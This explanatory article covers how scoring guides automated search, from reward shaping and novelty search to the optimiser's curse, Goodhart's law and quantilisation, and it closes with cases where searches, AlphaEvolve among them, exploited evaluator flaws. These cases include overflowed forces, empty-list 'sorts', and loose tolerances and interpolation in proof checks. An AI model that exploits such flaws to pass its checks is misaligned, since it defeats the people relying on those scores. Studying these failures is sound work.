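A graded score was not enough in the Nikodym experiment. The score always improved when more points were left out of the set, but AlphaEvolve found the best constructions only after the prompt mentioned that about q^(3/2) points could be left out. The scoring was the same both times, so the prompt probably made the difference, but it could have been luck, because Georgiev and colleagues do not say how often they repeated each version.

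In *DeltaEvolve*, Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) tested how scores guide a search by running the AlphaEvolve framework with small OpenAI models on five tasks. One version hid the scores from the LLM but still put the best programs in its prompt. Another showed the scores but picked the programs at random.

| Task (higher is better) | Standard | Scores hidden | Programs picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
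| Black-box optimisation | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Hexagon packing | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Symbolic regression | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Equation solver | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Efficient convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Each setting has only one figure, so the small differences between the first two columns mean little, but the drop in the last column is large. The score seems to affect the search almost entirely by determining which programs the LLM sees. For a system that keeps its top few programs, this also means that only the ranking matters, including ties, so doubling every score would change nothing.

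Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that an LLM can learn from a score how good a program is, but not why. The Nikodym hint didn't include the reason either. One difference is that the hint showed how much room for improvement was left, which a score of, say, 0.9 does not. The formula itself may also have been a clue. Since q is the square of a prime p, q^(3/2) is p³, which might steer an LLM towards constructions that use the square root of q, or towards a published result it had seen in training. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Such hints are available only when somebody already knows, or correctly guesses, how good the answer can be.

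### Rewarding progress towards a goal

A conventional reinforcement learning system has no prompt, so designers have to put any advice into the reward. If the only reward comes at the goal, an untrained system that acts at random may never receive it. Designers therefore add small rewards for partial progress, which is called reward shaping.

The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which describes training a system to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the system for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point,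 because part of every circle earned a reward and the rest was not penalised.

Klassen gives a simplified version with numbers. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A step forward and a step back therefore gain 2 − 1 = 1 point. If there is no time limit and late rewards count as much as early ones, another such round always adds to the total, so reaching the goal is never the best choice.

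Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the value of a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The theorem is that every optimal policy for the new rewards is optimal for the old ones, and vice versa.

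The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Along a path from s₀ to sₙ, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so shaping adds Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) in total, which is zero for a circle. In the bicycle example, if Φ rises by 3 with each step forward, shaping adds 3 to a step forward and subtracts 3 from a step back, and the round trip totals 2 − 4 = −2, as it did before the shaping. If every run ends in the same final state, the added amount depends only on where the run started. With γ below 1, the value of every policy from a state s changes by −Φ(s). In both cases all policies gain or lose the same amount, so their order stays the same and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

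Ng and colleagues also show that the condition is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, can then make a worse policy optimal.

But the theorem covers only which policies are best, not how long a learner takes to find one. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies it and doesn't help the learner at all. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which would make learning easy, but anyone who had those values would already have solved the problem. In several standard algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its first estimate of each state's value. A good estimate therefore shortens learning, but a bad one has to be corrected through experience, and training may end before the learner has gathered enough.

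### Mazes with dead ends

Distance to the goal is a natural basis for a potential. Ng and colleagues used it in one experiment on an open grid, where moving closer is progress. In a maze it can mislead, because the shortest route may start by leading away from the goal.

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested such a case by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze in a fixed time. They scored each network by how close the robot was to the goal at the end. A potential based on distance, added up over the whole run, would rank the robots the same way. Reaching the goal gets the top score, so the highest-scoring candidate is the right one. But the mazes contained dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder maze a robot had to pass through regions with much lower scores to get out of them.

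Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal except to check whether a robot has reached it. It describes each robot's behaviour, here by the position where the robot finished, and scores the behaviour x by its average distance from the k most similar ones:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The first robot to finish in a dead end scores well. Later ones score less and less as the spot fills up, so robots that finish somewhere new become the parents, even if they end up further from the goal.

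Each run could test up to 250,000 robots. As a control, Lehman and Stanley also tried random selection on the two enclosed mazes. These are the runs that solved the maze:

| Maze | Distance score | Random selection | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | – | 5 of 100 |

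In the medium maze both scores always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and the distance score about 56,000. In the hard maze the distance score did no better than chance. Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to be deceptive, so the result shows how bad the problem can get, not how common it is. They report that novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, a task they had not designed to be deceptive.

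The last row of the table gives the results for a maze with two outer walls removed. A robot could wander off into empty space and always finish somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search failed almost as often there as the distance score, and the difference was not significant. Novelty search works best where the environment limits how behaviour can vary.

In workshop slides, Stanley describes an example from Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by choosing the ones they like. Users had bred a picture of a skull, but a search that scored images by their likeness to that skull got terrible results, even after 30,000 generations. The images that had led people to the skull did not look like skulls, and people had kept them because they found them interesting for other reasons. Stanley argues that more accurate image matching would have made the results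 worse, because it would have rejected those images even more reliably.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search gives no credit for quality, which is a drawback when users want a candidate that is good as well as unusual. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced a compromise named MAP-Elites. The user picks a few features, such as a program's length and its memory use, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The search then repeats these steps:

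1. Pick a stored candidate at random and change it slightly.
2. Measure the new candidate's features to find its cell, and compute its score.
3. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the candidate already there. Otherwise discard it.

A candidate therefore competes only with others in the same cell. If the cells were squares of the maze floor, a robot that finished in a far corner would keep its place however many robots ended up in the dead end near the goal, and its descendants might find the way round. At the end, the user has a map of the best candidate found in each cell. The map can also provide alternatives, for example when a robot is damaged and its usual way of walking no longer works.

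The 2015 paper describes its experimental data as preliminary and not a basis for firm conclusions about performance. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that the method also needs a great many evaluations. This is because the number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. With ten ranges for each feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. The best candidates in different cells often have much in common, so Vassiliades and Mouret propose concentrating the search on the region where those candidates lie.

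Designers of program-writing systems have adopted both ideas. Jiang and colleagues list novelty filters and MAP-Elites among the techniques used in AlphaEvolve's 2025 successors, such as ShinkaEvolve and GigaEvo.

### Choosing which differences count

Someone still has to decide what makes two candidates different, and a critic could say that this only moves the problem of writing a good score elsewhere. Lehman and Stanley accept that the novelty measure, like a fitness function, has to fit the task. In the maze, the task was to reach a certain position, and they compared candidates by their final positions. That choice gave the search a good deal of information about what mattered, even though it did not include the goal's location.

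They reply that the choice does not have to be very precise, and support this with further experiments in the hard maze. In one set they recorded the robot's position up to 200 times during a run, which gives a description with 400 numbers and an enormous range of possible behaviours. Novelty search did about as well as before. In another they made the description coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating robots that finished in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, 40 times each, and only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 robots. The slowest grid had 16 squares and took about 117,000 robots on average, three times as many as the original version.

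Novelty search did much worse when it described each robot only by its distance from the goal, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That was still better than using distance directly as the score, which solved it in 3 of 40 (4 of 40 in this part of the paper). Describing robots this way treats those at the same distance from the goal as the same, even if they are in quite different parts of the maze, so the search can miss a robot that has found the way out.

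These experiments partly answer the objection. They show that a designer who has picked the right kind of difference can be imprecise about the details. But apart from distance to the goal, every description tested was some record of where the robot had been. None used the robot's speed or the number of turns it made, for example, so the experiments do not show what happens when the designer picks a feature that has little to do with the task.

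In a maze, it is easy to guess that position is the feature that matters. It is harder to know which features of a program or a molecule will matter, and there is no agreed way to measure differences in qualities such as mathematical interest. MAP-Elites has the same limitation, since its user defines the features. If the grid records only length and memory use, any faster program with similar values will replace a slow one built on a promising new idea.

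## Why the top-scoring candidate is worse than its score

MAP-Elites, like the other searches described so far, treats each candidate's score as accurate. But most evaluators contain some error. A timing test varies from run to run, a set of test data is only a sample, and a simulator simplifies the system it models. A search that keeps the highest scorer therefore favours candidates whose errors happened to raise their scores.

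### The optimiser's curse

An evaluator is unbiased if its errors average out to zero for every candidate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even with an unbiased evaluator, the top-scoring candidate's true value is on average lower than its score. In the paper's example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer’s curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

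Real differences between the options reduce the gap, but less than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of that paper's figures after a reader found an error in the simulation. When the three true values are 1 apart, the highest estimate is for the best option 73% of the time, and it is still too high by 0.54 on average (the original figure was 0.22).

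An optimiser compares far more than three options. Suppose each candidate's true value U and its error are independent standard normal variables, and the score is V = U + error. The expected quality of the best of 1,000 candidates follows in four steps:

1. V is the sum of two independent variables with variance 1, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.414.
2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal variables averages about 3.241, so the highest score averages 1.414 × 3.241 ≈ 4.58.
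3. U and the error have the same distribution and contribute to V in the same way. On average, then, half of any score is true value: E[U | V = v] = v/2.
4. Selection uses only V, so this also holds for the winner, whose true value averages 4.58/2 ≈ 2.29.

This is consistent with the evaluator being unbiased, since candidates worth 2.29 score 2.29 on average. But the user has to estimate a candidate's worth from its score, and candidates that score 4.58 are worth only 2.29 on average.

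The search is still worthwhile, since a random candidate is worth 0 on average. Searching a million candidates would raise the winner's true value to about 3.44 and its score to about 6.88. The best of the original 1,000 is worth 3.24 on average, but the search usually selects a different candidate.

One way to do better is to try fewer candidates and score each of them several times. Averaging m scores cuts the variance of the error to 1/m. Let h(n) be the average of the largest of n standard normal variables. With 1,000 evaluations in all, the highest average score is then h(1000/m) × √(1 + 1/m). A share 1/(1 + 1/m) of it is true value, so the winner is worth

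h(1000/m) / √(1 + 1/m).

For m = 4, h(250) is about 2.819 and √1.25 is about 1.118, which gives 2.52.

| Candidates | Scores for each | Winner's average score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 500 | 2 | 3.72 | 2.48 |
| 250 | 4 | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.63 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.55 | 1.53 |

Someone who judged these plans by the winner's score would choose the first, although three others find better candidates. Splitting the scoring unevenly works better than any of them. Scoring 800 candidates once, scoring the top 20 ten more times each, and picking the highest average of all eleven scores gives a winner worth about 2.9. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly recommends examining the apparently best choices most closely.

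### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is one of four ways in which a proxy can fail under selection, according to Manheim and Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy score selects for both the goal and the noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team chosen by height. Height correlates with ability, so the team will be better than a random one, but it won't consist of the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form of Goodhart unavoidable for any inexact measure.

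In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones. Suppose x units of fertiliser bring a benefit of x − x²/100, and a farmer who has never used more than 10 units scores each plan by x. Up to 10 units, the score overstates the benefit by at most 1. But the benefit peaks at 50 units and falls to zero at 100, while the score keeps rising. The relationship can also change abruptly, for example when a wind gauge starts to read too low because the wind is stronger than it was built to measure.

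Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. A developer might use a map of wind speeds to place windmills, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind, even if the map was perfectly accurate beforehand. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. But selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

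Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to kill.

Selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal forms. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the adversarial form can also arise in an automated search, even though nobody in it intends to cheat, because a large and rich enough search space will contain candidates that themselves act adversarially. They also suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, the forms tend to appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. The ordering is informal, but it is a good reason not to assume that correcting for noise also fixes the other forms.

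### When more selection stops helping

In the example with 1,000 candidates, more selection always finds better ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether this holds depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

The table below compares three of their cases, assuming that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the error is independent of them. It shows the average true value of the candidates kept when the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, or follow a power law in which the chance of an error above x is x^(−2.5) for x ≥ 1. Candidates picked at random would average 0.50.

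| Error | Top 50% | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Exponential | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Power law | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

To reach a score of 10, a candidate worth 1 needs an error of 9, while a candidate worth 0 needs an error of 10. With normal errors, the better candidate reaches that score about 15,000 times as often. With exponential errors, it does so 2.7 times as often, and this ratio is the same at every high score. With the power law, the ratio is only 1.3 and falls towards 1 as the score rises, so a very high score provides almost no evidence of quality.

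El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm by losing what earlier selection had gained. If the error is independent of true value, keeping the top scorers can't be worse on average than picking at random, because a higher true value never lowers a candidate's chance of selection.

The effect of selection depends on how the error's tail compares with that of the true values. If true values also follow a power law and the error's tail is thinner, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates approaches 1. If the error's tail is thicker, that correlation becomes negative, though this may take a great deal of selection. In one example with small errors, the harm appeared only at about the top one in four million candidates.

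Correlation can also make the problem look worse than it is. In the example with normal values and errors, the correlation between V and U is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.25 within the top 0.1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it goes to zero as selection continues. Yet the average true value keeps rising, because it is always half the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign.

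### When the error depends on the candidate

An evaluator's errors often depend on the quality of the candidate, although it is convenient to assume they don't. A badly written program, for example, may be more likely than a good one to trigger a fault in the evaluator.

Suppose a candidate's score is its value plus an error. Half the candidates are sound and worth 1, with an error equally likely to be +1 or −1. The other half are faulty and worth −10, with an error that is usually −0.05 but is +20 one time in 401. Both kinds of error average zero and have a variance of 1. In batches of ten, the winner is nearly always sound, and winners are worth 0.85 on average. In batches of 1,000, at least one faulty candidate scores 10 about 71% of the time and beats all the sound ones. Winners of these larger batches are worth −6.8 on average, compared with −4.5 for a random pick.

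El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such harm can be unlimited. In their construction, the true value has no lower bound, and worse candidates have errors with heavier tails. The expected true value falls without bound as selection continues, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose evaluator underestimated how strongly past recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between score and true value was 0.8. The version with the highest score had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. The simulation shows that the top-scoring version can be far worse than the best one even when score and true value are strongly correlated, though they do not offer this simple model as proof that real systems behave this way.

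Majka and El-Mhamdi examined two kinds of dependence. In the first, U and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b, where a > b, and covariance c. At a high threshold v, the candidates that pass have an average true value of about

v × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4 and b = 1, the factor is 0.8 if c = 0, about 0.71 if c = 1 and exactly 1 if c = −1. Dependence changes how much of the score is real, but selection still helps in all three cases. If the condition a > b fails, selection can do harm even when every distribution is normal. For example, the factor is −0.25 with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. However, score and true value are then negatively correlated from the start, which a small trial would reveal.

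In the second kind, true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and low values tend to come with large power-law errors. Selection then drives the average true value towards zero, its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi call only this outcome "strong", so their definition is narrower than the one from 2024. They report that a thinner error tail makes the decline faster, the reverse of what happens with independent errors.

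That finding holds for comparisons at the same score. With a smallest error of 1 and a threshold of 100, the average true value is about 1/10,000 if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², and about 1/1,000,000 if it falls as 1/x³. But the share of candidates that reach the threshold is about the same as the average true value in each case. If a user keeps a fixed share of candidates instead, the thickness of the tail makes almost no difference to their average true value in this example.

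### One test set, thousands of selections

When the evaluator is a set of test questions, part of its error comes from which questions happen to be in the set. Overfitting occurs when good results on the data used do not carry over to new data, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat it as a case of Goodhart's law.

If 1,000 programs guess at random on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best program scores about 51.6%, which overstates its accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. With n questions and k programs written in advance, the overstatement is roughly proportional to √(ln k / n), so it grows slowly as the number of programs increases.

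In a search, however, later candidates depend on earlier scores. As an extreme example, suppose a search generates 1,000 random answer sheets, reverses every answer on those that score below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote. Each sheet now matches the answer key on only about 50.4% of the questions, but these small advantages add up, and the majority vote scores about 60%. It would score 50% on new questions. In such a search the overstatement grows roughly as √(k / n), so thousands of selections can overfit even a fairly large test set.

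Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder in 2015 to limit this problem in machine learning competitions. The scoreboard shows a new score, rounded, only if it beats the best so far by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a step of one percentage point, one of the first hundred random answer sheets will probably pass 51%. After that, the chance that any of the others passes 52% is about 3%. Nobody then knows which sheets were slightly above average, so there is almost no information to use in the majority vote.

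However people choose their k submissions, the best score the Ladder reports stays close to the best true score among them. With n test questions, the error is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Thousands of submissions add little to this bound, but because of the cube root, halving it takes about eight times as many questions.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in the same year, gives out more information. It compares a candidate's average score on an open training set with its average score on a hidden holdout set. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the user gets the training score and learns almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ by more, the user gets the holdout score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The noise prevents any single example from having much influence on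 the answers. The number of hidden examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and roughly with the square root of the number of times the two scores differ by more than the threshold.

Both methods work by withholding information, which makes them poor guides for a search. Under the Ladder, nearly all candidates tie, much as they did with the sparse score for the secret string. It therefore makes sense to give the search a graded score on one data set and use these methods on another to decide whether the record has really improved. Neither method helps if the test data are unrepresentative, because the training and hidden sets then share the same bias.

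### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each score with a prior, an estimate made before any scoring of how true values are distributed. In the normal example, this halves every score, so the user expects 2.29 from the winner instead of 4.58. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions a parallel paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data help determine the prior.

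Halving every score corrects the forecast but leaves the same candidate on top. A correction can change the choice when some scores are more precise than others. A comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of coins. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine have random errors with a standard deviation of about 8, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, so choosing the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the exact one.

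Other commenters ask where a suitable prior would come from. Here the labels themselves provide a rough one. The nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, and the errors alone would produce 66.5, so only about 7% of the variation seems to be real. The labels average 48.6, and moving the 60 most of the way towards that average gives 49.4, slightly less than the exact box. Nine boxes are too few to trust that figure much, but the thousands of scores in a search are enough to estimate the spread well if the size of the errors is known.

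Shrinking can improve the choice even when every score has the same kind of error. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, true values are standard normal and the error is either +10 or −10. A score of 11.3 almost certainly means a true value of 1.3, and a score of −7.8 almost certainly means a true value of 2.2, so the candidate with the lower score is almost certainly better.

The method fails when the assumed error distribution is wrong. With the power-law errors in the table above, a candidate that scores 2 has an estimated true value of about 0.69, while one that scores 100 has an estimated true value of about 0.50. A user who assumed normal errors would choose the candidate that scores 100, even though the other has the higher estimated value. The method also fails if the errors depend on quality in a way the prior does not include. Demski and Garrabrant note that Bayesian estimates often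 require too much computation, and they doubt that a prior can account for problems in candidates optimised to look good under that same prior.

### Repeating the measurement

Scoring a candidate repeatedly removes only errors that change from one measurement to the next. If the +20 error in the faulty candidates occurs at random each time, scoring them a second time will identify 400 out of 401 of them, but if it comes from a fixed flaw in the evaluator, the faulty candidates will score 10 every time. The edge counter in the graph problem, for example, always returns the same number for the same graph, so scoring a graph again gives no new information.

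Repeating a measurement helps less when the errors have thick tails, even if they are independent. With the power law above, averaging four scores makes a very large error only about eight times rarer. For the Cauchy distribution, whose tail is thicker still, the average of any number of measurements is as unreliable as a single one. The median is much more reliable. If one score in 1,000 has a huge positive error, the median of five scores has one only about once in 100 million cases.

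### Stopping early

Stopping the search early gives a worse result whenever errors are normally distributed, makes no difference with exponential errors once they have reached their plateau, and gives a better result with power-law errors. In the table, the result with power-law errors is best when the search keeps roughly the top half of candidates.

For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that a user should keep at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.9, that is nearly half the candidates, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict for normally distributed errors. In the example with 1,000 candidates, ρ is 0.71, so the user would have to keep every candidate, even though the top-scoring one is worth 2.29 and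 a random one 0.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful. They do not prove this, and the claim is too strong when people know the error distribution. But it is convincing when the errors that matter are rare. A trial with 20 candidates drawn from the sound and faulty ones would probably show nothing wrong. Occasionally checking the top-scoring candidates with a better method can reveal a decline during the search.

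People who train language models often use a softer limit, a penalty on how far the trained model's behaviour moves from the original model's. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty is unreliable when errors have heavy tails.

Suppose the original model produces outputs with a mistaken reward of R with probability R^(−2.5), and training raises that probability to 1/√R. This adds about √R to the average reward, but only about 2 ln R / √R to the divergence from the original model. For R = 1,000,000, one output in 1,000 changes, and the average reward rises by 1,000 with a divergence under 0.03, though the model is no more useful. With thin-tailed errors, such outputs are so improbable under the original model that the penalty for producing them is large. The reward models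 that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have thin tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may not.

### Drawing from the top fraction

Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2015 as an alternative to choosing the top-scoring candidate. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, the user starts with a trusted distribution of candidates in which the average overestimate is at most c, keeps the top-scoring fraction f, and picks from it at random. Even if all the overestimation is in that fraction, the expected overestimate of the chosen candidate is at most c/f, so the bound holds whichever candidates the evaluator overrates. With c = 0.05, the bound is 0.5 for the top 10% and 5 for the top 1%.

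In the example with sound and faulty candidates, a random pick from the top 10% is worth 0.86 on average, because only about one in 80 of those candidates is faulty. A pick from the top 1% is worth −0.37 on average, and a pick from the top 0.1% is worth −10, because all of those candidates are faulty. Demski and Garrabrant see this risk in the method, since a smaller f seems to improve performance until it suddenly doesn't. They also ask where the trusted distribution should come from and how anyone would estimate c. If the tail is so thick that the average error is infinite, as with the Cauchy distribution, no finite c exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

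With normal errors, quantilisation gives up quality for protection the user does not need. In the first example, a random pick from the top 10% is worth 1.24 and one from the top 1% is worth 1.88, compared with 2.29 for the top-scoring candidate of 1,000. Quantilisation also suits some tasks poorly, such as breaking a mathematical record, which requires the extreme candidate.

Selection also compounds in an evolutionary search, because each round starts from the candidates the previous round kept. If children closely resemble their parents, three rounds that each keep the top 10% select about as strongly as one round that keeps the top 0.1%. The guarantee applies to the distribution the user trusted at the start, but after a few rounds the search no longer samples from it.

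## How searches exploit errors in the evaluator

Unlike a lucky measurement, a flaw in the evaluator raises the score of every candidate that triggers it. The search handles the higher score like any other improvement, so it keeps the candidate and builds on it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. It distinguishes misspecified fitness functions, which reward something other than what the researcher wanted, from bugs in a simulator or hardware.

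### Wrong goals and wrong physics

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement. At first he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel further. The fault was in the fitness function, which counted falling as travel. The simulated physics was right, since a real tower also gains speed as it falls. Sims fixed the fault by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

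In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft on a carrier's deck. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The software was applying a force so large that the number didn't fit in the computer's memory and became zero, so the simulator reported no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. The fault was in the simulation, since the goal itself was reasonable.

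A perfect simulator would distinguish the two kinds, because the falling tower would keep its score but the brake software would not.

A third case involved both an error in the evaluator and an unstated requirement. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The model gave the wrong energy for that arrangement, and nobody had specified that atoms must stay apart, because no physicist would propose putting them in the same place. After a patch, the search found low-energy arrangements that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

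A corrected objective can fail as badly as the original. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some scored well simply by being tall. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but they came from long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

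Lehman and colleagues chose surprising accounts from 90 submissions, so their collection cannot show how often such surprises occur. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between the intended goal and the goal being scored.

### Why the author of the evaluator misses the flaw

People test an evaluator on candidates they can imagine, which are mostly sensible. Suppose one candidate in a million triggers a flaw. A person who tests 100 candidates has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, but a search that scores three million independent candidates has a 95% chance.

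Many flaws are easier to find than that, because a candidate can exploit them a little at a time. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using coarser time steps for robots with fewer cells. With coarse steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out with a force that required no energy from the robot. The robots evolved to have only a few cells and moved across the floor by vibrating. The flaw had a graded score, like the one described for the secret string, so the search could find it through small improvements.

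An exploit is also often simpler than a real solution. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, once had to fix a program that sorted numbers. The tests checked that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. This took one step instead of the many needed to write a correct sorting routine.

Test data can also contain shortcuts. In one experiment, evolved neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last. Randomising the order removed the shortcut.

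### A curve drawn through valid points

Georgiev and colleagues describe in detail an error they made while testing whether AlphaEvolve could reconstruct a known result about graphs. For a large graph, let ρ be the share of all pairs of points that are joined by an edge, and t the share of all triples that form a triangle. The problem is to find C(ρ), the smallest possible t for each ρ. Razborov had already proved the answer.

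AlphaEvolve had to return 100 lists of numbers. The evaluator turned each list into a graph and plotted it as a point (ρ, t). It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area counted as better. AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than the one under Razborov's curve, which is impossible.

The mistake was in the lines joining the points, even though every point could be valid. If a graph consists of two equal groups with every possible edge between the groups and none within them, then ρ = 1/2 and t = 0. With three equal groups, ρ = 2/3 and t = 2/9. Halfway between, at ρ = 7/12, the straight line passes through t = 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119. The true curve bulges upwards there, so the line runs through combinations of ρ and t that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut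 off as much of these bulges as possible. It had no information about the mathematics involved, since the team had not told it what problem it was solving.

The repair uses a bound that holds between the points. For any ρ ≤ ρ′,

C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ).

A graph at (ρᵢ, tᵢ) therefore proves that C is at most tᵢ everywhere to the left of ρᵢ, and at most tᵢ + 3(ρ − ρᵢ) to the right. The new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measures the area under all of them. This area is never smaller than the true area under C.

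For the stretch from ρ = 1/2 to ρ = 2/3, the two scores compare as follows:

| Graphs submitted | Area with straight lines | Area with valid bounds |
|---|---|---|
| The two end points | 0.0185 | 0.0288 |
| The end points and the best graph at 7/12 | 0.0192 | 0.0243 |
| Area under the true curve | 0.0194 | 0.0194 |

Submitting the extra graph makes the result worse under the first score, although it adds correct information, and better under the second. With the new evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged on the right curve.

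The team noticed the mistake quickly because the optimum was known. If the problem had been open, an area 5% below the best known value could have been mistaken for a new record until somebody checked the lines.

### Conditions checked only approximately

A related weakness appeared when AlphaEvolve worked on a problem about convex polygons. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many of the points in virtually the same spot.

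For example, cutting a sliver of width 10⁻¹² off each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 leaves a hexagon with two vertices near each original corner. Each vertex is at distance 1, to within about 10⁻¹², from the four vertices near the other two corners. A verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would accept this hexagon as a counterexample to a question that is still open.

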